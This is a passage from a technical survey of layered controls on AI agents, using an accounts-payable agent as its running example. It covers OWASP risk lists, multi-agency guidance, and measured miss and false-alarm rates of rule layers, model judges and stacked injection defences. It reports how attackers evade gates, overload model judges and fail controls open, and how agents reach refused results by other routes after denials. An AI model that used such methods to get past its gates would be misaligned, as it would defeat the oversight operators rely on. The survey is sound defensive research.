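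| Insecure inter-agent communication | Spread between agents |
| Cascading failures | Spread between agents; runaway consumption |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | None; it weakens human approval |
| Rogue agents | Harmful action on the agent's own initiative |

Human–agent trust exploitation can make an action gate less reliable. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, confident, polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. An approval screen for the accounts-payable agent should therefore show the account on file and the payment history, taken directly from the accounting system, alongside the agent's reasons for paying.

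Microsoft has linked its own products to this list in an announcement. It restricts agents to predefined actions to reduce tool misuse, and uses monitoring to detect prompt injection and compromised agents. It links no product to memory poisoning in the announcement, but refers readers to a guide that covers every entry. Microsoft sells these products and gives no measurements of how well they work.

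Data theft and runaway consumption have no separate entries in the agentic list, but OWASP's list for LLM applications, updated in August (OWASP, 2026), includes both. Sensitive information disclosure ranks second, behind prompt injection, and unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth. Invicti reports that OWASP no longer considers a limit on the number of requests sufficient and also calls for spending caps and circuit breakers.

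#### Excessive agency

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and only unbounded consumption rose further. Excessive agency means an application can take damaging actions when the model's output is wrong or manipulated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists the causes as too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. OWASP recommends fewer tools, with narrower functions and permissions. The agentic list contains a similar principle, "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

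Like least privilege, these measures apply before any control in the threat table.

#### Votes and incidents

The new ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one-quarter to 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which OWASP could classify 6,639. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible, but the counts can't rule out that injection does less harm than practitioners fear, or that victims don't recognise it.

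Misinformation, in contrast, ranked low in the vote but high in the incident record. An agent that acts on a wrong answer can make a wrong payment even when there is no attacker and no hostile text for a filter to find. A company that spends most of its security budget on injection filters may therefore be neglecting a more common cause of harm.

### Official guidance

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the May 2026 guidance that ASD's ACSC published. Unlike OWASP, they limit what organisations should use agents for, advising only low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. A company that followed this strictly might let an agent match invoices to orders, but would have a clerk make the payments.

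The agencies write that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, which is consistent with the threat table. They recommend human approval for high-impact actions and say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents. This would add little protection if all the agents used the same model and read the same forged invoice, because they would probably make the same mistake.

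The US standards agency, NIST, has not yet issued its planned controls for agents. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls, which an overlay adapts to one type of system. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Campus Technology, August 2025) reported that the agency planned a public draft of the first AI overlay in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026.

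NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five proposed use cases for overlays, including single agents and groups of agents. In early December 2026, the page offered only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, with no overlay for agents. NIST had renamed the project on 20 October, without altering the earlier documents, because a presidential order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

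### Recommendations and measured effects

The official guidance and the OWASP lists contain expert recommendations, which can be sensible even when untested. The table lists five common recommendations alongside the closest measurements from tests of single controls.

| Recommendation | Closest measured effect |
|---|---|
| Filter inputs for injected instructions | Anthropic's probes removed about 70% of successful attacks on three of four models in a coding test |
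| Have people approve high-impact actions | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands during long coding sessions; people with only 18 actions to review stopped about 60% of overreaching ones |
| Filter outgoing data | One filter missed every secret disguised with a simple letter substitution |
| Limit spending and calls | Caps reduced the cost of a malicious tool, but the attack still worked on most models |
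| Look for unusual behaviour | Detectors caught 64% to 99% of attacks in different tests, with false-alarm rates of 1.5% to 27% |

The agencies' advice on human approval matches the results least well. But they recommend approval only for high-impact actions, which reduces the risk of approval fatigue.

The marks for poisoned memory have the least evidence behind them. In a survey, Chu examined ten benchmarks for agent security, including AgentDojo, and found none that tests attacks across sessions. Chu recommends tests with at least five session changes between when an attacker plants a note and when the agent uses it.

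## How layers are combined and how much each one adds

Most of the eight threats have more than one control that can stop or limit them, so operators usually run several. How much each extra control adds depends on whether it catches what the others miss and on what happens when one of them stops working.

### One payment through a control stack

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for £4,200 and the accounts-payable agent proposes to pay it. The table shows how one reasonable stack of checks would handle the payment, with a sensible setting for what happens if each check breaks down.

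| Order | Check | If the check breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input filter scores the email for hidden instructions | Fail open: the email passes, marked as unscreened |
| 2 | Rule layer checks that nobody has paid the invoice, and sends payments to new accounts to the clerk | Fail closed |
| 3 | Rate control reserves £4,200 of the day's £5,000 allowance | Fail closed |
| 4 | Model judge compares the payment with the clerk's request | Fail closed, or ask the clerk |
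| 5 | Clerk phones the supplier, if the account is new | Fail closed: without an answer, the payment waits |
| 6 | Anomaly monitor examines the session while the payment waits in a ten-minute queue | Fail open: the payment goes out, and the operator learns that the monitor is down |
| 7 | Data control checks the confirmation email to the supplier | Fail closed |

The input filter can fail open because several other checks follow it before a payment is made. If it failed closed, a faulty classifier would block all of the agent's mail. The checks in rows 2 to 5 should fail closed because they control the approval of a payment that may be hard to reverse. The anomaly monitor can fail open because it only rechecks an approved payment. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, from a small open-source project, divides actions in a similar way. The software denies risky actions when it can't confirm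 they are safe, but lets some low-risk reads continue.

A check can also fail because someone configured it wrongly. In a tutorial for its Agent Control Specification, Microsoft has developers point the tool-name setting at a field that doesn't exist, and the next call is denied.

If every check can block a payment and none can approve one alone, their order doesn't affect which payments go through. It does affect the cost. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a denial skips the remaining checks, so it makes sense to run the cheap ones first. Suppose the rules take 1 millisecond and block 2% of calls, while the judge takes 2 seconds and blocks 1%. The average time per call is:

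- Rules first: 1 + (0.98 × 2,000) = 1,961 ms
- Judge first: 2,000 + (0.99 × 1) ≈ 2,001 ms

This order saves only 2%, because most calls are harmless and go through both checks anyway. The saving is much larger if the rules can also approve calls. If they handle 90% of calls without the judge, the average time falls to about 201 ms. Codex's sandbox reduces its judge's workload in a similar way.

However, a call that the rules wrongly approve then gets no second check. This is how all 51 harmful file edits in AmPermBench got past Claude Code's gate.

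### The multiplication argument

The usual case for layering is that miss rates multiply. If one gate misses a share p₁ of harmful actions and another misses p₂, the share that gets past both is

p₁ × p₂

Two gates that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%. This assumes that every gate checks every action and that their errors are independent, meaning the second gate is as likely to catch a harmful action the first one missed as any other. If a forged invoice gets past both gates for the same reason, the second adds no protection against it.

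### Rules and judges tested together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this assumption on 1,119 agent actions, such as shell commands. Of these, 560 should be blocked, 379 allowed and 180 flagged with a warning. The rule layer consists of 174 text patterns. The four judges are GPT-5.5 and three Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus. The rule layer and the judges each received the proposed action but not the user's request.

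| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Opus missed 59 harmful actions. The rule layer caught 52 of them, and Haiku caught 30. On its own, Haiku is slightly more accurate than the rule layer, but it adds less to Opus because the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

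Yang converts these results into a number of effective layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). Rearranging the formula gives gⁿ = P, so n is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the measured joint miss rate.

- Rule layer and Opus: g = √(0.1339 × 0.1054) ≈ 0.1188, so n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.1188) ≈ 2.06
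- Haiku and Opus: g ≈ 0.1054, so n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) ≈ 1.32

The rule layer and Opus together work about as well as two independent layers, while the two judges together work about as well as one and a third. These estimates are uncertain because they come from few joint misses, with 95% intervals of 1.72 to 2.48 for the first pair and 1.16 to 1.49 for the second. Across all the pairs, a rule layer with a judge was equivalent to between 1.80 and 2.13 independent layers, and two judges were equivalent to between 1.21 and 1.57.

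Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, which scored between 1.31 and 1.43 when paired with each of the others. The allied cyber security agencies suggest approval by several agents. Based on Yang's results, this would protect less than the number of agents implies, even if each agent ran on a different company's model.

Judges may miss the same actions because some actions are hard to assess. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how difficulty is measured, and can't determine what causes the rest. Disguised commands don't seem to explain the rest, since encoded or indirect commands fooled two judges at once less often than other commands of similar difficulty, but this comparison rests on very few cases.

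### What another gate adds

Some verdicts in Yang's study were "review", which sends the action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. The figures so far count these escalations as catches. The next table also shows the results if they count as misses.

| Stack | Harmful actions missed, escalation a catch | Harmful actions missed, escalation a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 |
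| Three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 7 |
| Rule layer and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2 |

If escalations count as misses, the rule layer paired with any one judge misses between 7 and 14 actions, which is fewer than all four judges miss together. If escalations count as catches, the four judges together miss 5, and only one pairing of the rule layer with a judge misses fewer.

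This difference comes mostly from GPT-5.5, which escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if escalations count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the counting method, and each time, counting escalations as catches favored the judge that escalated most.

The right method depends on how many harmful actions the person reviewing escalations stops, and Yang's study had no human reviewer. Earlier studies suggest that this share varies. If the reviewer stopped 60% of the harmful actions escalated to them, as people with few to review did in Yan's experiment, GPT-5.5 and the reviewer would together miss about 4.8% of all harmful actions. If the reviewer stopped only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did in long coding sessions, they would together miss about 8.7%.

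Yang also measured how much a new gate adds to a stack of three judges. For each of the four possible trios, Yang counted the harmful actions that the trio missed and the new gate caught, then added up the four counts. With escalations counted as misses, the results were:

| Gate added | Its miss rate alone | New catches, summed over four trios |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud-computing rules | 11.1% | 86 |
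| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

A gate's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how much it added to the stack. The rule layer and the judges had similar miss rates, but the rule layer added almost four times as many catches. The extra cloud rules made the rule layer more accurate but didn't improve the stack, because the judges already caught the same actions. The blocklist missed most harmful actions but caught a few that the judges let through.

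An operator choosing a new gate should therefore test it on harmful actions that the existing controls miss. For the accounts-payable agent, a rule that checks each payment against the account on file would probably add more than a second judge, because both judges might accept a forged invoice that fits the clerk's request.

### Limits of Yang's results

Yang's test had no adaptive attacker. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and then has to fool only the judge, Opus. If Opus did no better on these rewritten actions, the combined miss rate would rise from 1.3% to at least 10.5%, which is Opus's miss rate alone. The attacker could also adapt the action to the judge.

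The rule layer also did much worse on unfamiliar cases. Its miss rate was about 6% on the two sets of actions that its developers had used to tune or extend the rules. On the third set, which covers areas such as cloud access and software packages, it missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%. At that rate, the rule layer would let through about half of the harmful actions a judge misses, even if their errors are independent.

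On a collection of shell scripts from another research team, every gate missed most of the harmful cases, with the rule layer missing 77% and the judges 60% to 73%. The rule layer's errors overlapped with the judges' more than in the main test, about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Much of this overlap came from cases difficult for every gate.

The main test doesn't prove independence either. Yang set in advance how strongly two gates' errors could be related and still count as independent. No pair of the rule layer and a judge met that standard after correction for multiple tests. The data are compatible with independence, but also with a moderate link that the test was too small to detect. The rule layer and the three main sets of actions also all come from Yang's own project.

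The difference between the two kinds of pair reappeared when Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions. In the original test, Yang had requested Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 handled 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those, only the log field naming the model showed the substitution. An operator who measures a stack should record this field for every call to catch any results that come from a different model than the one requested.

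### Which layer stopped an attack

Yang tested gates on written actions, without a working agent. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) ran complete attacks on three agent products, each with five models. The attacker posed as another agent and tried to make the target install a program that would steal files. Han used three versions of the attack and ran each combination 20 times, for 900 runs. Han also recorded the traffic between each agent and its model, and so could identify where an attack stopped.

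| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| Model started, then broke off | 124 | 13.8% |
| Agent's software blocked the attack | 82 | 9.1% |
| Attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The 9.1% understates how well the agents' software worked, because most attacks never reached it. The model followed the attacker's instructions in 325 runs, and the software stopped 82 of those, or about 25%. An operator could not tell from an attack success rate of 27% alone whether it needs a better model or better software controls.

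The three products used the same five models but had very different results.

| Product | Model refused | Stopped later | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

Hermes attached a warning to each incoming message that its sender was untrusted. OpenClaw noted only that the message came from another agent, and Claude Code added nothing. In follow-up tests, Han found that labelling untrusted content made the models markedly better at recognising an attack. A simple input control can therefore make the model a stronger layer of defence.

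OpenClaw's models refused less often than Claude Code's, but the attack succeeded about half as often against OpenClaw because it stopped more attempts later. Comparing only refusal rates would have wrongly ranked Claude Code as more resistant to the attack.

These percentages don't estimate the risk in ordinary use. Han designed the attacks to produce a variety of outcomes, not to succeed as often as possible. Claude Code also ran with other companies' models and received messages through a channel it doesn't normally support.

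### False alarms accumulate

A harmful action succeeds only if every gate misses it, but one mistaken gate is enough to stop a harmless action. Extra gates therefore reduce misses and increase false alarms. If each of k gates has a false-alarm rate of a, and all errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m harmless actions is

1 − (1 − a)^(km)

Anthropic first measured a 0.4% false-alarm rate for auto mode. At that rate, a session with 200 actions and one gate has a 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55% chance of at least one false alarm. The table shows how the chance grows with more gates of the same quality.

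| Gates | 20 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 18% | 55% |
| 2 | 15% | 33% | 80% |
| 3 | 21% | 45% | 91% |

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in unusual sessions, so fewer sessions would be interrupted than the table shows, but some would be interrupted repeatedly. With one gate, the average would still be 0.8 false alarms per 200 actions.

Gates can also raise false alarms on the same actions, which reduces the number of harmless actions they stop in total. In one part of Yang's study, the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. They had 6 of these in common, compared with about 1 expected by chance, so using both would have stopped 28 harmless actions instead of about 33. Those 6 were commands that looked like data theft or network probing.

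A published false-alarm rate may not apply to an operator's own system. Yang's records for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show 6 false alarms on 379 harmless actions (1.6%) in one collection and 76 (20.1%) in another. The recorded model version was the same, but the actions were presented to it differently.

An operator could reduce false alarms by blocking an action only when two gates both flag it, but a harmful action would then get through if either gate missed it. In Yang's test, the rule layer and Opus combined this way would have missed 75 + 59 − 7 = 127 of the 560 harmful actions (22.7%), more than either gate missed alone.

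### The Agent Control Standard

A company that uses agents from several suppliers may have to rebuild its control stack for each one, because the products let outside software intervene at different points. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to standardize those points. The security company Zenity started the project, which published version 0.1 in May 2026. OWASP announced in September that it had taken over the standard.

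The standard is built around hooks, which Fogel (2026) describes in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* as callbacks that the agent's host software runs before an action. Each hook sends details such as the tool, its arguments and earlier turns to a separate program called a Guardian Agent, which returns a verdict. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor to the standard.

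A draft of the Agent Control Standard defines 16 hooks and five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask and defer. Every compliant system must cover the start and end of a session, the request, each tool call and its result, and the agent's answer. Hooks for storing memories and starting helper agents are recommended but not required. A company worried about poisoned memory or attacks that spread between agents would need to check that a product includes these hooks.

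The rule layer, rate control and model judge for the £4,200 payment could all run behind the standard's tool-call hook. The company would still have to choose the gates and test how well they work together.

#### When no verdict arrives

The project's standard and Microsoft's specification have opposite defaults for when a control breaks down. Project member bar-capsule (2026) writes in *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* that the standard lets the action proceed by default and records that no verdict arrived. Operators can choose to deny the action instead. Microsoft's specification denies the action by default.

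Failing open is especially risky when several gates depend on one program. Suppose the rule layer and Opus judge from Yang's study both run inside a Guardian that is unreachable 1% of the time. If actions proceed during an outage, the joint miss rate rises from 1.25% to (0.99 × 1.25%) + 1% ≈ 2.2%. An attacker who could cause outages would raise the rate further.

Example code can introduce the same weakness by accident. When Rock Lambros of Zenity reviewed the first version of bar-capsule, its code for Claude Code and the programming tool Cursor treated any verdict it didn't recognise as permission, so a typo in "deny" would have let the action run. The messages also didn't follow the standard, and the tests missed this because the example agent code and example Guardian contained the same mistake. The developers then corrected both faults and added checks against the official message format.

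#### Gaps and adoption

According to an entry in the Agent Control Standard's issue tracker, version 0.1 doesn't specify what an agent should do after a "defer" verdict, so two compliant products might handle it differently. The roadmap in a copy of the project page lists a sample Guardian for version 1 and support for denying or modifying actions within MCP itself for version 3.

Adoption of the Agent Control Standard (ACS) is also uncertain. *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (Montenegro, 2026) found in June that major toolkits, including LangGraph, AutoGen and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, had not yet built in support. Microsoft had released its own specification six days after ACS, with the same initials but different hooks and verdicts. Montenegro, an analyst who supplied a supportive quote for the ACS launch announcement, expects the fragmentation to last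 because platform companies benefit from controlling how customers govern their agents. A regulatory requirement could change that.

Montenegro also argues that hooks can't determine whether a person who approved only a goal authorised a particular action. If a clerk tells the accounts-payable agent to clear the backlog by Friday, a hook can stop the agent before it splits a large payment in two. But the Guardian can't determine from the clerk's request whether splitting payments is allowed, so the company has to supply that rule.

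## Where controls interfere with one another

Each added control causes its own false alarms, but some combinations of controls lose far more legitimate work than those false alarms account for. One control may change the text another reads, or use up time and quotas another needs.

### Sixty-six stacks compared

In *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, Chen and colleagues measured interference among 13 published defences. Nine of them mark, rewrite or filter the text that goes to the model, one restricts the available tools, one checks proposed tool calls, and two clean tool results. Because these could form 19,045 ordered stacks of one to four defences, the researchers tested only five stacks of four and every shorter stack they could make by leaving defences out. After removing duplicates and adding an undefended agent, they had 66 configurations. They ran each one on 40 ordinary tasks and 240 attacked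 ones in AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. Follow-up tests brought the total to 26,222 runs.

| Stack | Benign task completion | Attack success rate | Attacked runs with a successful attack or any call that could change something | Time per benign task | Tokens, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 53.9% | 15.2 s | 1.00 |
| Delimiters, tool restriction | 77.5% | 0.4% | 47.9% | 22.6 s | 0.60 |
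| Task Shield, CommandSans | 50.0% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 934.7 s | 3.03 |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, Task Shield, CommandSans | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.8 s | 3.14 |

The four-defence stack finished 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. In 240 attacked runs it never sent a message, made a payment or changed a file, so its attack success rate of zero is as weak a sign of security as CaMeL's. It was also the fastest of the four, probably because most of its runs failed early.

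The defences' separate losses don't explain this result. Alone, the four complete 67.5%, 72.5%, 57.5% and 72.5% of tasks, in the order of the table. If each reduced completion by the same proportion in the stack as it does alone, the stack would complete

80% × (67.5/80) × (72.5/80) × (57.5/80) × (72.5/80) ≈ 40%

Spotlighting and CommandSans account for much of the damage. By the same calculation, an agent using both should complete 61% of tasks, but it completed 20%. Other pairs worked well together. With Spotlighting and Task Shield, the agent completed 72.5%, more than with either alone, although a difference of a few tasks in 40 may be chance.

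The drop to 5% also depends on the model. With the same four defences, the agent completed 47.5% of tasks on Qwen-Max and 50.0% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 77.5% and 82.5% without defences. A loss of about 30 percentage points is still large, and combining delimiters with tool restriction did better than the four-defence stack on all three models.

Chen and colleagues then wrote attacks for three of the stacks, using knowledge of the defences and their order, and ran 100 against each.

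| Stack | Successes against the stack | Successes of the same attacks with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters, tool restriction | 8 | 18 |
| Task Shield, CommandSans | 11 | 44 |
| Four defences | 8 | 14 |

On these figures, the two additional defences gave no extra protection. The comparison is loose, because each stack faced its own attacks and a result of 8 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 15%. Task Shield with CommandSans let the most attacks through, but it also stopped the largest share of those that worked on an undefended agent. The four-defence stack was also no longer perfectly cautious, because in 39 of these 100 runs it made a call that could change something or the attack succeeded.

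### Three ways one defence breaks another

Thirty-eight ordinary tasks failed under the four-defence stack. Three of the researchers compared each failure with records of the same task under single defences and shorter stacks. They attributed 30 failures to interaction between defences and 6 to a single defence, and left 2 unclassified. The most common symptom was a malformed tool call, often free text where the software required structured data.

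To find out how such failures start, Chen and colleagues traced individual cases with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

#### Information lost on the way

In one task, the agent has to post a message to the Slack channel with the most members. It reads four membership lists, finds that "general" has four members and the others have one or two, and proposes to post there. Task Shield blocks the message because it never received the lists and so can't confirm that "general" is the right channel.

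When the researchers forwarded the user's request, the lists and the details of each lookup, the task succeeded in three repeated trials. When they removed only the lists, the task was blocked again. This error occurs even when Task Shield runs alone, but stacking controls creates more places where evidence can be lost. In the same task, a paraphrasing defence reworded the message, so the agent posted a sentence the user hadn't written.

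#### The wrong order

Another task asks the agent to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. CommandSans ignores anything shorter than eight characters, so it would normally skip this seven-character title. But Spotlighting adds an eight-character marker to each word, which lengthens the title to 23 characters. CommandSans then deletes "Help" as an instruction, and the agent writes " me".

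With CommandSans first and Spotlighting second, the agent copied the title correctly in all four trials. This order can also save money because it can reduce model calls. It avoided 6 of 28 in a task that involved two short names.

#### Too broad a scope

Spotlighting also marked a file's ID, so when the agent passed the ID to the tool that edits files, the tool reported that no such file existed. Exempting IDs from marking fixed the problem, but exempting them only from cleaning did not, because CommandSans recognises an ID by its digits and the marker had already hidden them. The accounts-payable agent would have the same problem if a defence marked account numbers, so the software should keep such fields separate from the text that defences may alter.

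### What the repairs restored

Chen and colleagues repaired three stacks by changing only what one defence passes to the next. The order of the defences stayed the same.

| Stack | What the repair preserves | Benign task completion | Attack success rate | Attacked runs with a successful attack or any call that could change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing, FocusAgent, repeated instructions, Task Shield | The user's original request | 32.5% → 40.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 24.2% → 18.8% |
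| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, Task Shield, CommandSans | The source of each cleaned passage | 5.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 12.5% |
| Delimiters, tool restriction, CommandSans | The delimiters | 50.0% → 52.5% | 3.3% → 0.0% | 33.3% → 23.3% |

The second repair restored some of the agent's ability to act, including some ability to do harm. None of the predefined attacks succeeded, but Chen and colleagues advise also testing any modified stack against attacks tailored to it. With the last repair, the agent completed one more task in 40.

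Removing defences would have helped more than repairing them. Taking the two cleaners out of the four-defence stack leaves Spotlighting with Task Shield, which completes 72.5% of tasks and lets 0.4% of attacks succeed. Repairs also can't restore what a defence has deleted. In two of the traced cases, passing on records of where the text came from made no difference because an earlier step had already removed the values the agent needed.

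The researchers turned their findings into 11 rules, such as keeping the original request available at every decision and protecting IDs from rewriting. They then had Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, repair six two-defence stacks that they hadn't used to write the rules. The task completion rate was 66.7% before repair, 85.4% when Codex had only the source code, and 100.0% when it also had the rules. Each stack faced only eight ordinary tasks. No attack succeeded even before the repairs, so the test can't show whether the repairs weakened security. Repairs can also harm a stack that already works, as when Codex, with only the source code, reduced one stack's completion rate from 100.0% to 71.4%.

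### Defences that left each other alone

The drawbacks of stacking controls aren't always this large. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences against poisoned memory on ordinary conversations with no attacks. Three screened what went into memory: a text filter, a check on each message's origin and a model that looked for suspicious messages. The fourth used a model to decide which retrieved memories the agent could trust. Together, the four defences increased token use by 4.5%, the sum of the increases from the two model-based checks, and caused no detectable loss of accuracy in answers to 255 questions.

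Features of the test probably explain the difference. Each defence either passes a message or memory unchanged or removes it, so none alters the text that the next one receives. The text filter and the origin check never blocked anything, and the third defence blocked only 3 of 750 messages. The agent only answered questions, so there were no file IDs or payment fields to damage.

Accuracy also didn't reflect all the unnecessary withholding by the check on retrieved memories. Used alone, the check withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and a review of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for only 2. Most of the missing memories didn't affect the answer, but an accounts-payable agent that lost a note about a disputed invoice might make a mistake.

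While building the stack, Bhowmik also found a fault in how the defences interacted. They were wrapped around one another in a way that cut the retrieval check off from the stored memories, so the check failed on every question. The crash made the fault obvious, but if the check had returned no memories without an error, the result could have looked valid.

### Retries after a denial

Agents may keep trying after a refusal. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents in locked-down environments. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 denials, mostly because the agents kept trying, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit a privilege block.

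If a rate control counts denied calls, those retries use up the agent's allowance. The strictest task budget described earlier allows ten tool calls, so an average run with a network block would exhaust it. Retries can also trigger an anomaly control. Yu and colleagues' fraud-style monitor treats retries and refused actions as signs of risk, so an honest agent that is repeatedly blocked by a badly written rule would look more like an attacker. This effect is inferred from the monitor's design, not measured.

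An operator can reduce the problem by giving denied calls their own, smaller limit. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes one version, in which the agent receives structured feedback and may retry a set number of times. After that, the gate blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history.

#### What a refusal should contain

A refusal without an explanation gives the agent no information about what to correct. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks each call against formal rules, and tested it with five small Qwen models acting as customer-service agents. In one condition, the agent learned only that the call had not run. In the other, it also learned which rule the call had broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

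| Refusal | Blocked calls | Distinct actions refused | Actions later completed properly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 983 | 620 | 34 | 68.9% |
| With rule and hint | 719 | 526 | 48 | 70.9% |

Explaining refusals to the agents cut blocked calls by 27%. The agents also completed slightly more tasks, but that increase could be due to chance. An agent with no gate completed 72.7% of tasks. Even with an explanation, the agents went on to complete only 9% of the refused actions.

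*KAIJU* (2026) instead returns a generic error. If the agent learns which pattern blocked its command, it can rephrase the command to avoid the pattern, and so can an attacker who controls the agent.

Hints can do harm even without an attacker. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, studied refusals that came with the ordinary advice developers write to help an agent work around a broken tool. With this advice, seven of nine models achieved the forbidden result by another route in 46% to 100% of runs, up from 3% to 30% without it. In the next table, which covers four of the models, a bypass means the agent achieved a high-risk result the gate had refused, and a recovery means it properly worked around a technical fault.

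| Defence | Bypasses | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Rule in the system prompt | 39% | 71% |
| Second model reviewing each call | 7% | 9% |
| No advice in refusals | 18% | 82% |
| No advice in refusals, and a memory of refused results | 0% | 82% |

The second model stopped most bypasses but also blocked most legitimate recoveries. Leaving the advice out of refusals, while keeping it in messages about faults, had almost no downside. The memory produces the final zero by design, because the software refuses any later call that would have the same result. The software has to recognise those calls, and in the experiment Lian and colleagues had specified which ones to look for.

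These findings are compatible with those of Sankar and colleagues. Their hints described how to get permission for the action the agent had proposed, and their gate checked every tool. The harmful advice described another way to get the same result, which the gate in that case didn't cover. For the accounts-payable agent, a good refusal would be "This account is not on file; the clerk must confirm it". It should not mention another payment tool, and the rule about unknown accounts should apply to every tool that can move money.

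### Guards with limits of their own

Stacking controls can slow an agent even when nobody attacks it. In Chen and colleagues' main test, ordinary tasks took 3.8 times as long with Task Shield alone, 7.6 times as long with CommandSans alone, and 61 times as long with both, or more than 15 minutes per task. At that speed, thirty payments made one after another would take almost eight hours.

Extra computation can't fully explain the delay, because the pair used only 6% more tokens than CommandSans alone. The model provider's rate limits may have made the defences wait. Bhowmik reports tokens instead of time because such limits inflate delays. But that explanation is a guess for Chen and colleagues' result, and a few stalled runs could also have raised the average.

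Guards use up token budgets as well as time. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) measured how many tokens a model uses to check each action in two coding agents. A single check used 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens in Claude Code and about 6,000 in Codex's command-line tool. If the guard and the agent share a budget of 200,000 tokens, the highest session limit described earlier, the Claude Code figures leave room for one to six checks. The guard should therefore have its own budget. Otherwise, a busy agent could use up the tokens needed to check it, or the checks could use up the agent's tokens and stop it partway through its work.

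#### Overloading a model judge

An attacker can also slow a guard down. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed text in web pages, files and messages to make model judges reason at great length before reaching a verdict. They tested a web agent on ten shopping tasks, varying what happened when the judge took more than 30 seconds.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Time per check |
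|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s |
| Attack, action allowed after 30 s | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s |
| Attack, action blocked after 30 s | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s |

When late verdicts counted as approval, the agent completed a purchase even though ten checks had timed out, including the one on the payment. When late verdicts counted as refusal, the software blocked 34 of 55 actions. These runs show the risk of each rule, but ten tasks are too few to rank the rules by task completion. A cap on the judge's tokens also requires a choice between approval and refusal, because the judge may reach the cap before it gives a verdict.

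The harm can spread to agents that never read the hostile text. In a test where several agents shared one judge, a single affected agent occupied it for more than 12 minutes. The others waited around two minutes each, and their throughput fell by 23.3%.

Several measures should help, although Zhou and colleagues did not test them. Each agent could have its own queue and quota at the judge, so that one agent can't delay the others. The response to a late verdict could depend on the action. For example, the accounts-payable agent could keep reading invoices while any payment waits for the clerk. The software could also remove the email that caused the delay from the prompt, where it would otherwise slow every later check. A judge that never receives tool results, like the one in Claude Code's March design, should be less exposed to such delays, because the attacker's text would have to reach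 it through the agent's own calls.

### Logs that hold too much or too little

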